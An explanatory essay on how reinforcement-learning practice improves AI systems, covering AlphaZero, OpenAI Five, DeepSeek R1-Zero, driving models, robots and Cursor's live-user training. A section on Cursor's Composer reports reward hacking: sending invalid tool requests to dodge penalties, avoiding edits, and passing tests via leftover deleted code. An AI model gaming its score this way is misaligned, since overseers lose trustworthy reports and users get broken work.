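$$1 - 0.95^{64} \approx 0.96$$

Practice can make a model much more reliable at a task it could already do. Suppose it raises the model's success rate on single tries from 5% to 60%. The furniture supplier's manager gets twelve times as many usable quotations, but the chance of at least one success in 64 tries rises only from 96% to nearly 100%.

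According to Mehta and colleagues, Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that much of what reinforcement learning adds on reasoning tasks comes from making the model more likely to produce solutions it could already produce before training. Researchers at Nvidia came to a different conclusion the same year with ProRL, a method that trains a model for much longer on varied problems. Their trained model solved some problems that the original had failed on every attempt.

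Later results support both sides. Cheng and colleagues' models became more reliable, but when given many tries at each problem, they solved a smaller share of problems than before. Sun and colleagues' model mastered puzzles that it had previously failed on every try.

These findings are easier to reconcile if practice works in small steps. Each update can reinforce only what the current model occasionally does, but after hundreds of updates the model may do things that the original would practically never have done. Sun and colleagues' model learned to do such things by earning partial credit for programs that were still wrong. A short run on tasks that the model already sometimes completes would mostly make it more reliable at them.

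An average success rate of 5% can also come from two different situations. If a model has a 5% chance on every task, it will solve about 96% of them at least once in 64 tries. If it always solves one task in 20 and never solves the others, extra tries won't help. Real results lie in between, as Surge AI's customer support model shows. Mehta and colleagues ran it and the original model three times on each of Toolathlon's 108 tasks.

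| Toolathlon tasks | Before practice | After practice |
|---|---|---|
| Solved on a single try, on average | 18.8% | 25.6% |
| Solved at least once in three tries | 29.6% | 35.2% |
| Solved on all three tries | 9.3% | 17.6% |

If every task had been equally hard for the original model, it would have solved 46% of them at least once in three tries and less than 1% all three times. After practice, the model solved six more tasks at least once and nine more all three times. Among the tasks it solved at least once, the share it solved all three times rose from 31% to 50%, so its reliability clearly improved. The six extra tasks may or may not reflect new abilities, because three tries are far too few to show what the original model could do.

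For paid work, reliability can matter as much as a new ability. Making 64 attempts is a reasonable substitute for reliability if a program can pick out the correct one, which is sometimes possible in software but usually not in office work. An attempt at a GDPx task cost $51 with Claude Opus 5.5, so 64 attempts would cost about $3,300, and an expert would then have to find the good one.

### Two views of the training market

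GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could handle many tasks it had no special training for because its pretraining covered a very wide range of text. Mechanize argues that reinforcement learning in enough varied environments should likewise let agents pick up unfamiliar work with little or no further practice.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel doubts that the current approach will lead to models that learn on the job as people do. He points out that developers pay to train models in one particular skill after another, such as using Excel or a web browser. People don't have to practice using every program they might need before they start a job. If models were close to learning the way people do, he argues, most of this advance training would be pointless.

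Developers' spending on environments doesn't show whether practice carries over, because they would buy environments whether each one brought a narrow improvement or a broad one. The experiments so far don't test Mechanize's prediction either, because the sellers' models practised in one simulated company, or in a few dozen worlds or categories of work, and the prediction is about a far greater range.

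Recent benchmark scores show rapid progress on at least some office work. The best score on APEX-Agents was 30% in February 2026. On a later leaderboard from Mercor, Gemini 4 Argon scored 82.4% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 73.5%. Some of the rise may come from practice for this kind of test, since Mercor's *Off-the-shelf data* catalogue includes training sets named after APEX-Agents and GDPval.

Opus 5.5 scored only 12% on GDPx. This could be because skills carry over poorly to unfamiliar work, but GDPx is also meant to be hard for the best models. A developer could test Mechanize's prediction directly by training copies of one model in 10, 100 and 1,000 environments and comparing them on occupations that none of them had practised.

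## Where has practice alone produced rapid mastery?

The most famous cases come from games. In 2017 AlphaZero, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, began with random chess moves, practised only against itself and overtook a champion chess program within four hours. Some researchers expect practice to produce similarly rapid mastery of science, software and office work.

The strong form of that expectation is that practice with feedback is enough to master any task quickly. The weak form limits this to tasks where attempts take few resources and success can be checked. Nearly all the evidence so far concerns the weak form.

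### Who makes the claim

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, come closest to the strong form. David Silver led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton helped found reinforcement learning. They predict that AI agents will gain superhuman abilities mostly from their own experience, because developers are running out of human data that could still improve a strong model. They also think human judges limit what an agent can learn, since it can't discover a strategy that its judges wrongly mark down. In their example, an AI system trained on expert answers from 300 years ago would have reasoned in Newton's terms, and would have needed contact with the real world to get further.

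Most work has no obvious score to practise against. Silver and Sutton argue that there are plenty of measurable quantities, such as profit, exam results and error rates, which a neural network could combine into a reward that suits the user's goal. At the furniture supplier, the reward for a quotation might depend on whether the client ordered, how much the order earned and whether anyone complained. Silver and Sutton sketch this method but don't test it.

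"Welcome to the Era of Experience" acknowledges that learning may not be fast everywhere. A new drug, for example, still needs real trials, which could slow progress. The paper also concedes that the game-playing systems never progressed from closed problems with exact rewards to open-ended problems in the real world. It predicts that agents that can operate computers will do so, but AlphaZero is only indirect evidence for that prediction.

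Silver left DeepMind in January 2026 to pursue the idea at a London start-up he runs, Ineffable Intelligence, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver*. He compares human data to a fossil fuel that provided a shortcut, and self-taught systems to a renewable source. He holds one of the strongest versions of the idea, aiming for a superintelligence that "self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge", according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*.

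By April the company had raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5.1 billion without an established product (Exame, *Quem é David Silver*, 2026). In June it chose Google Cloud to provide its computing, with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips (Stanciuc, *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*, 2026). As of September, it planned to build superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems (Kahn, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, 2026). The funding suggests that investors are confident in Silver, but it is little evidence of whether the method works outside games.

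Sutton has also co-founded a company, Oak Lab. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* summarises his "big world hypothesis", that the world is vastly more complex than any simulator, so an agent has to keep learning as it works. If he is right, the simulated practice that led to success in games won't be enough for most jobs.

The weak form has more cautious supporters. DeepSeek's researchers see great potential for solving any task that a verifier can judge, however hard it is for people, but they consider writing and other tasks without a reliable verifier an open problem. The OpenAI team behind OpenAI Five, a system that plays the video game Dota 2, expected more narrowly that their methods would work for any contest between two teams if a developer could run hundreds of thousands of simulations of it at once.

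### Chess in four hours

AlphaZero's neural network looks at a position and produces a probability for each move, $\mathbf{p}$, and an estimate of the final result, $v$. Before each move in practice, the program runs 800 simulations of how the game might continue, guided by the network. These give it a better set of move probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. When the game ends with a result $z$ (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss), training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to reduce

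$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term improves the network's prediction of the result, the second makes the network favour the moves that the simulations favoured, and the third keeps its parameters small.

AlphaZero's network gets detailed feedback at every move, whereas a language model practising with a pass/fail score gets at most one bit of information per attempt. Because AlphaZero plays against itself, its opponent is also as strong as it is, so its games are rarely too easy or too hard to learn from.

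*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) reports that AlphaZero surpassed Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, after four hours of training. AlphaZero trained for nine hours in total, playing 44 million games against itself. The fully trained program then played a 100-game match against Stockfish, winning 28 games, drawing 72 and losing none.

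AlphaZero trained so quickly because it played its practice games in parallel on 5,000 of Google's AI chips, called TPUs. A single chip would have needed about five years. If it played at a steady pace, AlphaZero had played about 19 million games by the time it passed Stockfish. A person playing ten games a day would need more than 5,000 years to play that many.

AlphaZero learned without human games, but its designers gave it the exact rules. Its simulations needed them to determine which position each move would lead to and who had won at the end. The designers also matched the network to the grid of the board and scaled the random variation in its play to the usual number of legal moves. During matches the program searched about 80,000 positions a second, so its strength came partly from inference compute.

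AlphaZero's skill was also narrow. Silver and colleagues trained separate copies for chess, the Japanese game shogi and Go. The Go copy took eight hours to pass the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The strongest earlier Go programs had trained for about 100 times as long as AlphaZero, so it could pass that version within hours without necessarily reaching the limit of what practice could do.

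### Dota 2 in ten months

In Dota 2, two teams of five players try to destroy each other's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and players can see only the parts of the map near their own units and buildings. OpenAI Five, an AI system, made about 20,000 decisions per game, compared with about 80 moves in a typical game of chess. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the system beat the reigning world champions 2–0 in April 2019.

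OpenAI Five, which plays the video game Dota 2, trained for 180 days over ten months. OpenAI said it played about 45,000 years' worth of games in that time, which would be roughly 500 million games at 45 minutes each. An earlier version had lost to professionals at the 2018 world championship, and OpenAI attributed the later version's improvement to eight times more training compute.

The system had a good deal of human help besides practice. It could play only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, the characters that players control. Each game uses ten heroes, so this limit cut the number of possible sets from about 90 trillion to about 19,000. Berner and colleagues also excluded items that let a player control several units at once, and wrote fixed rules for what to buy and when. Since a win or loss gives very little information about 20,000 separate decisions, they added rewards for things like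 collecting resources. Team members who knew the game chose these rewards, which Berner and colleagues considered important for success.

The game's publisher kept changing the rules while Berner and colleagues were also changing their program. To avoid starting again each time, they developed ways to transfer what the old network had learned to a new one, and used them more than 20 times. They switched to one newly released version of the game eight days before the match with the champions.

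Once the design was settled, they trained another agent from scratch. It needed only a fifth of the compute and beat the original in more than 98% of games. The paper says the training took two months, but the dates it gives are less than four weeks apart. Either way, a large part of the original ten months went into working out how the agent should practise, which a company would also have to do if it wanted an AI system to master a new kind of work.

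Berner and colleagues also found that, early in training, processing eight times as much play per update let the agent reach a given skill level about 2.5 times faster but used about 3.2 times as much compute. They suspected that the speedup would be larger later in training, when the problem gets harder, but they didn't test this.

The agent also learned faster when it trained on recent play. At first, its copies played whole games before sending in their data, which by then could be hours old and was often useless or even harmful for training. The final system sent data after about half a minute of play. It could learn from such short stretches partly because the extra rewards came during the game.

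### Mathematics from a pretrained model

DeepSeek's R1-Zero is the best-known case among language models. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, gave a pretrained model problems in mathematics, programming, science and logic, and rewarded it for correct answers in the right format. They showed it no worked solutions at this stage. Its success rate on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, which in log-odds is as large a gain as from 50% to 95%.

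The run had 10,400 steps of 512 attempts each, or about 5.3 million attempts. If it used the 100,000 GPU-hours mentioned earlier, it would take a little over eight days on 500 GPUs. That is much less time and far fewer attempts than OpenAI Five's training took.

But R1-Zero started from a base model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, including a great deal of mathematics and code. Guo and colleagues say that this training lets the model write plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning can then pick out and strengthen the good ones. Some of the web pages in the training data contained answers by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned indirectly from them.

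A rough calculation shows how much went into this starting point. The model uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and at six operations per parameter and token, pretraining took about

$$6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}$$

operations. That is about 50 times as much as the whole training of OpenAI Five, which took roughly $6.7 \times 10^{22}$.

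Practice explains R1-Zero's improvement in the sense that the model's size didn't change. But the model also learned to write much longer answers, so part of the gain comes from more inference compute. When the researchers doubled the maximum answer length at step 8,200, performance and length both jumped. Khatri and colleagues found that bigger models gain more from practice. It therefore makes little sense to divide the credit for the result between practice and scale.

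The experiment with random rewards described earlier is another reason to doubt that practice taught R1-Zero most of its mathematics. Half of the runs improved sharply even though the rewards taught them no mathematics. That experiment used a different model and different problems, but some of R1-Zero's gain may likewise have come from abilities its base model already had.

R1-Zero's skills were also uneven. It did better than about 80% of human contestants on Codeforces, a site for programming competitions, but scored only 12.2% on Aider-Polyglot, a test of editing code in several languages. On another test, it followed all the instructions in a prompt less than half the time, and it sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one answer. The reward didn't cover these things, so practice was unlikely to improve them. Mixing languages would matter in paid work, because a manager would send back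 a quotation that was half in the wrong language even if the total was right.

Guo and colleagues turned R1-Zero into the more usable R1 by adding written examples, human preferences and further training. The score on Aider-Polyglot rose to 53.3%. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests bug fixing in real software, R1 scored 49.2%, only six points higher than R1-Zero. Guo and colleagues say they did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because checking each attempt took too long.

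AlphaProof, another DeepMind system, is a purer example of practice in mathematics. It writes proofs in a formal language, and a program checks every step. According to Silver and Sutton, it started with about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians, generated 100 million more through practice, and became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. R1-Zero's researchers left proofs out of its training because they had no good way to check proofs written in ordinary language.

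Results since then have been stronger but harder to interpret. Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 improved steadily over a long period of practice. This is good evidence that practice keeps helping when answers can be checked, but it doesn't show how much a weaker base model would have gained from the same practice.

### Superhuman players with simple weaknesses

Even a program that beats every human champion can have a weakness that an amateur can exploit. KataGo is a Go program that learned mainly by playing against itself, much as AlphaZero did. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained another program solely to beat it. Their program played ordinary Go poorly, but it found a trap that worked repeatedly against KataGo.

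The opponent let KataGo's stones form a ring around a small group and then gradually surrounded the ring. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it could no longer be saved. The trap was simple enough for a good amateur to learn, and one amateur used it to beat top Go programs without computer help during play.

The likely cause is that strong players hardly ever build such rings, so self-play provided almost no practice with them. KataGo's developers then added examples of the trap to its training, and researchers tried further rounds of attack and defence and a different type of network. These defences helped against the original trap, but newly trained attackers still beat the defended programs.

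Berner and colleagues looked for similar weaknesses by opening OpenAI Five to the public for four days. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games, or about 99% excluding abandoned games. Twenty-nine of the 3,193 teams beat it, winning 42 games in total. During training, the researchers had varied the heroes and items at random and had the agent play a fifth of its games against older versions of itself, which probably made it less vulnerable to unfamiliar strategies. But four days gave players little time to find weaknesses, and Wang and colleagues had used a program to search for them.

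A high average success rate is therefore weaker evidence of mastery when other people benefit from an AI system's mistakes. Suppose the supplier's assistant handles 99% of clients correctly but grants an extra discount whenever an email mentions an expired offer. Once a client notices this, they can make the assistant repeat the mistake every time they write.

### What the successes have in common

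| | AlphaZero, chess | OpenAI Five | DeepSeek-R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | 9 hours | 10 months | About 8 days on 500 chips |
| Compute for practice | 45,000 TPU-hours | $6.7 \times 10^{22}$ operations | 100,000 GPU-hours |
| Attempts | 44 million games | Roughly 500 million games | 5.3 million answers |
| Starting point | Random moves | Random play | Model pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens |
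| Feedback | Result under exact rules | Result plus hand-made rewards | Known answers and program tests |
| Other human help | Rules, network suited to the board | Scripts, fewer heroes, over 20 redesigns | Choice of problems, answer format |

All three systems needed very little compute per attempt. A practice game took AlphaZero less than four seconds on one chip, and an answer took R1-Zero a little over a minute of GPU time. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, that answer cost about four cents, compared with $51 for a single attempt at a GDPx task with Claude Opus 5.5.

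The feedback was also hard to exploit. The rules of chess determine who wins, so a program can't win by pleasing a judge. Guo and colleagues did not use a neural network to judge R1-Zero's reasoning because they had seen models learn to exploit such judges in long training runs. When they later needed one to score helpfulness, they used it only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps.

The systems practised under almost the same conditions as in their later tests. A simulated game of chess is a real game of chess, and competition problems in training are the same kind of problem as those in the exam, but a simulated client who wants 40 desks only approximates a real one.

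MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, mastered chess, shogi and Go without a built-in copy of the rules. Instead, it learned to predict what its moves would lead to. But it still practised in an environment that enforced the rules and reported the winner, so its feedback was as error-free as AlphaZero's.

Being able to make many attempts and check them reliably isn't enough, though. In the puzzle experiments by Sun and colleagues, a program could check each answer perfectly, but the model never solved the harder type of puzzle because it had no successes to learn from. AlphaZero avoided this problem by playing against itself, so its opponent was always as weak as it was. OpenAI Five earned rewards long before it could win, and R1-Zero could already solve some of its problems. DeepSeek's claim that a verifier is enough, however complex the task, is therefore too broad. The model also needs a way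 to earn some reward early on, and for paid work that has so far usually meant starting from a great deal of human knowledge.

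## Why is practice slower on most paid work?

AlphaZero could play millions of chess games in an afternoon because each game took seconds, ended in a definite result and followed rules that never change. Paid work rarely has all three features. Suppose the furniture supplier lets its assistant practise by sending quotations to real clients, and counts an order as a success. A bad quotation can lose a client permanently, and clients may turn down a good one because a rival is cheaper. They may also take three weeks to answer, and the price list may change before enough answers arrive to learn from.

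Even noticing an improvement could take years. Suppose 30% of quotations lead to an order, and a better version of the assistant would raise this to 32%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the supplier would need about

$$\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.30 \times 0.70 + 0.32 \times 0.68)}{0.02^2} \approx 8{,}400$$

quotations from each version. At ten quotations per working day, the comparison would take almost seven years.

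Developers of self-driving cars, robots and coding assistants face the same obstacles in different proportions, and they have found ways around some of them.

### Driving

A self-driving car can't practise by having accidents, but a model can learn a good deal from recordings of people driving. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) used 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers at Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company. The recordings cover 5.6 million miles and exclude any miles the cars drove themselves.

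The model receives five seconds of a traffic scene, including the road, the traffic lights and the movements of nearby road users. It then predicts the next 11 seconds for eight of those road users as a series of small movements, much as a language model predicts tokens. The team trained 84 versions with 0.9 million to 118 million parameters. As with language models, the prediction loss fell along a power law as training compute grew, although it seemed to be approaching a floor.

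For a given amount of compute, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model would be, and it needed much more data. With ten times the compute, a developer should make the driving model about 4.3 times larger and use 2.8 times as many examples. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that driving takes so much data because most of it is uneventful, such as driving straight ahead. A situation that arises once in a million miles would appear only five or six times in their recordings. Even when practice is easy to repeat, it is less useful if nearly every repetition is the same. Similarly, a supplier may have thousands of routine quotations on file but few examples of unusual tenders.

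The models also drove in a simulator for 30 seconds at a time, choosing a new action ten times a second. A run failed if the car caused a collision, or if it travelled a much longer or much shorter distance than the human driver had in the same situation. Failures fell as pretraining compute grew, so better prediction led to better simulated driving.

No model learned from its own attempts, so none of this was practice. The standard also limits what the models could achieve, since a car that drove safely but much faster or slower than the person would fail. Some of the other road users in the simulator were recordings, which can't react to the car. Others were models that imitate people, so the traffic was only as realistic as those models. A simulated client for the furniture supplier would have the same weakness.

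Recordings of other drivers could make data cheaper. In a smaller experiment, Baniodeh and colleagues found that ten miles of recorded driving by other road users were as useful as two to three miles by Waymo's own cars. But Waymo's cars made all the recordings, so footage from other sources might be less useful.

### Robots

Robots can practise on real objects if their mistakes do little damage, such as crumpling a box. In *π\*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) describe how robots from the company Physical Intelligence learned from their own attempts at folding laundry, assembling cardboard boxes and making espresso. Before this practice, the robots' model had been pretrained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations with many kinds of robot, and then trained on demonstrations of the particular task.

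In each round of practice, the robots attempt the task and a person labels every attempt as a success or a failure. In some attempts, an expert takes over the controls to correct a mistake. A second network learns from these labels to estimate how many steps remain until the task is complete. If the estimate suddenly rises after a movement, the movement was probably a mistake.

The training program uses these estimates to label each action as better or worse than a threshold. The robot's model then learns from both good and bad actions, with the label as part of its input. In use, it always receives the "good" label. The labels turn a single result from a ten-minute attempt into feedback on individual movements, so the model learns more from each attempt than it would from a pass or fail alone.

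Two rounds of this improved results considerably.

| Task | Attempts per round | Result after two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 300 | Over 90% success, 50% more items folded per hour |
| Assembling boxes | 960, including 360 with human corrections | About 90% success at folding and labelling, twice as many boxes per hour |
| Folding one T-shirt with the collar facing up | 600 | 97% success |

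Progress wasn't always steady. The rate of box assembly fell after the first round of practice before it doubled. On espresso and a wider range of laundry, the final robots completed more than twice as many tasks per hour as before practice and failed about half as often. One robot made espresso for 13 hours without stopping.

Much of the gain was in speed. If a robot's success rate rose from 70% to 85%, its failures would halve, but it would complete only 21% more tasks in the same number of attempts. To double its output, it would also have to make 65% more attempts per hour. With T-shirts and shorts, the success rate passed 90% after the first round, and the second round mainly made the robots faster.

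The time each attempt takes is the main limit on this kind of practice. The box robots had up to ten minutes per attempt, so 1,920 attempts could take 320 robot-hours. At that pace, a single robot would need about 100 years to make the 5.3 million attempts that DeepSeek's R1-Zero made. Amin and colleagues got good results from so few attempts partly because the demonstrations had already taught the robots reasonable movements. Their method relies on chance and human corrections to find new ways of doing a task, which might not be enough for a robot that fails every time at first.

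People also had to label the robots' attempts, correct mistakes and put everything back for the next try. For example, someone has to unfold the laundry before a robot can fold it again, while a program can reset a simulated office in seconds.

### Practice on live users

Software is easier to practise on than laundry, but a simulation of a computer still lacks a realistic user. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain how Cursor, which makes an AI-assisted code editor, uses its customers' reactions instead. Cursor sends a version of its Composer model to users, turns their responses into scores, and uses the scores to update the model. It then tests the new version for unexpected faults, releases it, and starts again. The cycle takes about five hours.

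Updates work best with fresh data, so speed matters, as it did for OpenAI Five. Live feedback is also noisy, since a user may delete good code after changing their mind. Cursor therefore collects billions of tokens from user interactions for each cycle, far more than most employers could supply.

In a randomised comparison with users, the method increased the share of Composer 1.5's edits that stayed in the code by 2.28%. Dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and waiting times by 10.3%. If users had kept 80 edits out of 100 before, they would keep about 82 after. This is a modest gain for so much feedback, but Composer had already practised in simulated environments, so it had probably already made the easier improvements. Jackson and colleagues don't report how many cycles these gains took.

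An earlier Cursor model, which suggests code as the developer types, showed larger changes. After similar practice on live users, a new version made 21% fewer suggestions and users accepted a 28% larger share of them. Taken together, these figures mean that the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed:

$$0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$$

Most of the improvement came from interrupting programmers less often with suggestions they didn't want. That helps programmers, but it doesn't mean the AI can write more of the program.

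A company can make up for noisy feedback by collecting it from many users. If it provided the same assistant to 1,000 furniture suppliers, it would see 10,000 quotations a day, and in less than two days it would have enough for the seven-year comparison. It would still have to wait three weeks for the clients' answers, and a habit that pleases one supplier's clients may annoy another's.

Composer's users usually respond to a suggested edit within an hour. As agents take on longer jobs, Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent but clearer, because people will judge a finished result instead of a single edit.

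### When the score rewards the wrong thing

Training a model on interactions with live users doesn't prevent reward hacking. Composer uses tools to read files and run commands, and Cursor originally discarded any attempt that contained an invalid tool request. Composer learned to send invalid requests deliberately when it was likely to fail, which kept the failure from being penalized.

A small example shows why. Suppose success scores 1, failure scores −1 and a discarded attempt has no score. On a task with a 20% success rate, an honest attempt scores −0.6 on average:

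$$0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times (-1) = -0.6$$

Training therefore penalizes honest attempts at hard tasks but does not penalize broken requests. Cursor fixed this by counting broken requests as failures.

The second case was harder to spot. Composer started asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the score penalised bad code but not code it never wrote. Asking is often right, since a good programmer would also settle an ambiguous request first. But the score never made asking worse than editing, so the share of responses with edits kept falling. Cursor noticed this in its monitoring data and changed the score.

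More simulated practice brings more opportunities of this kind. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many artificial tasks as Composer 2. In one type of task, an agent removes a feature from a working program, and Composer has to rebuild it so that the program passes its original tests. Cursor found that practice at this scale led to unexpected reward hacking as the model became more capable. For instance, a model that found a leftover copy of the deleted code could pass every test without programming anything.

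Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a greater risk with live users but also harder to sustain, because people who need working code will complain. Complaints limit reward hacking only if users notice the fault and have a reason to report it. If the supplier's assistant were rewarded only for orders, it might learn to give every client a discount. Orders would rise and no client would complain. Rewarding profit would prevent this, but it might encourage the assistant to hide the delivery charge in the small print.

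Some paid work gets no practice at all because, as Ord points out, reinforcement learning reaches only skills that developers can check automatically and care enough about to train. He concludes that benchmark scores are now a less accurate guide to untested skills than they were before reasoning models. AI may therefore have improved much less at editing novels or settling disputes between employees than these scores suggest.

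### How people improve with practice

People also improve quickly at first and then more slowly. In *Mechanisms of Skill Acquisition and the Law of Practice* (1981), Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom showed that the time people need for a task tends to fall as a power of the number of times they have done it:

$$T_N = T_1 N^{-\alpha}$$

Here $T_1$ is the time for the first attempt, $T_N$ the time for the $N$th, and $\alpha$ the rate of learning. If a new office assistant takes 40 minutes to prepare the first quotation and $\alpha$ is 0.3, the tenth takes 20 minutes, the hundredth 10 and the thousandth 5. Each halving requires ten times as much practice as the one before.

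The curve resembles those for AI systems, but people learn much more from their first few attempts. In Khatri and colleagues' basic set-up, a model makes 768 attempts before a single update. The office assistant would finish the 768th quotation in less than six minutes.

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the law of practice describes how fast people work, while the experiments measure how often language models succeed. The assistant also starts with years of schooling, as the model starts with its pretraining. But their feedback differs in an important way. A manager can tell a sensible assistant once that the discount doesn't apply to delivery and never need to repeat it. A model that practises with pass/fail scores has to work this out by comparing quotations that succeeded with ones that failed.

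### Learning on the job

Dwarkesh Patel considers models' inability to learn on the job the main gap between them and employees. People become more useful over months in a job because they learn what their colleagues want and which mistakes to avoid. Most models keep the same parameters after release, so they don't improve like this, however many corrections a user makes. Ord reports in *Broad Timelines* that in 2025 Patel thought there was about an even chance that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person.

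Writing the lessons down is a partial remedy. The furniture supplier could keep a file of corrections, such as "never discount delivery", and have the assistant read it before each quotation. This works well for rules and facts, but less well for things people find hard to put into words, such as how to tell when a regular client is annoyed and needs a phone call.

Cursor's method shows that a model can also keep changing after release. But each update combines reactions from a great many users, so one user's corrections have almost no effect on the model they get back. Cursor is exploring versions for particular organisations and types of work, which would bring its method closer to what Patel has in mind. But a single office might produce too little feedback for a model to learn from.

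Retraining a model repeatedly can cause problems. To prevent their robots' model from drifting over several rounds, Amin and colleagues returned to the original pretrained model each time and trained it on all the data collected so far. An employee who had to relearn the whole job whenever something changed would be very expensive. In simpler settings, though, Xi and colleagues' agents forgot little when they moved from one environment to the next.

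### An unfamiliar game

A model can also learn during a task, without changing its parameters, by keeping track of what it has tried. The non-profit ARC Prize Foundation tests this with ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games, all of which people can solve. The games come without instructions, so the player has to discover by experiment what the controls do and how to win.

When the test appeared in March 2026, the best AI, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% with the standard software that allows like-for-like comparison, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

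On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with software that included OpenAI's features for context management, which control how much of a model's earlier work remains available to it. The 37-point gain came from the software, since the model was the same. An agent that loses track of what it learned ten minutes ago may benefit more from better notes than from more training.

The results are strong evidence that models can handle more than they have practised. It is harder to tell how much of their performance came from a general ability to learn, because developers may have trained their newer models on similar games.

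The results don't show that Astra could learn an office job in the same way. The games have most of the advantages of chess, because a failed try does little harm, the game reacts at once and the goal stays the same. A new employee who tried every button in the ordering system to see what it did would soon be fired. ARC-AGI-3 also doesn't test whether a model still knows a game's rules a month later. On GDPx, Astra scored only 9.6%, partly because of its safety filters.

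### More tokens or more time

People can often succeed at an unfamiliar task by spending more time on it. In 2026 Ord asked whether AI models benefit as much from ten times the tokens as people do from ten times the time. If they do, a developer could make up for a model's lack of practice by having it use more tokens.

Earlier evidence suggests that models often run out of useful things to do. In a previous essay, Ord compared the cost of human and AI work on METR's software tasks. A software engineer costs about eight times as much for an eight-hour task as for a one-hour task. With AI agents, extra computation at first lets them complete longer tasks, but eventually further spending achieves almost nothing. Ord notes that the proportional rise in human cost is unsurprising, because METR defines a task's length by how long people take. The plateau for agents is therefore more informative.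 In a July note, METR (2026) likewise says that returns fall off faster for agents than for people on most tasks, but that this could change.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* focuses more on the part of the curve before the plateau. In that part, agents use more computation on bigger tasks, much as people spend more hours on them, so the cost stays at about the same fraction of a person's pay. The curve flattens later for better models. If that continues, the plateau will matter less and less for ordinary jobs.

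Ord replied on the discussion page that the early part of the curve looks even better than this. Judging by eye, he thought some agents' time horizons grew as the fifth power of compute or faster, so doubling the compute would let them complete tasks at least 32 times as long. He took this as a further reason to treat the two parts of the curve separately. An agent can therefore be very cheap to use on tasks within its range but not worth its cost on tasks slightly beyond it.

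Driving models show a similar limit. Baniodeh and colleagues improved small models by increasing the number of possible paths they generated for each scene, from 8 up to 1,024. Beyond a certain point, a larger model performed better with the same amount of computation.

Some tests may stop agents before they reach their plateau. *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* (joelbkr) gives the example of a machine learning test on which people with doctorates scored about twice as high as the best agent but had four times as long. The difference in time mattered little in 2025, when agents stopped improving after a few hours, but joelbkr expects models from April 2026 to make better use of a larger budget. On WeirdML, a set of 19 unusual machine learning tasks, a person would probably need several hours per task, worth hundreds of dollars, while the agents spend a few dollars at most.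 Low scores on such tests could partly reflect the agents' small budgets.

Very long tasks can also exceed the one million tokens that GPT-5.6 Sol can read at once, and its software then has to replace earlier work with a summary. In a comment on his results, Ord guesses that extra tokens help somewhat less from that point on. Dividing the work among ten agents with 900,000 tokens each doesn't avoid the problem, because they can't all read each other's work in full and have to exchange summaries too.

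Spending extra time on a task also makes people better at later ones, whereas spending extra tokens usually doesn't do this for a model. An office assistant who spends a week on a difficult tender, for example, will be faster at the next one.
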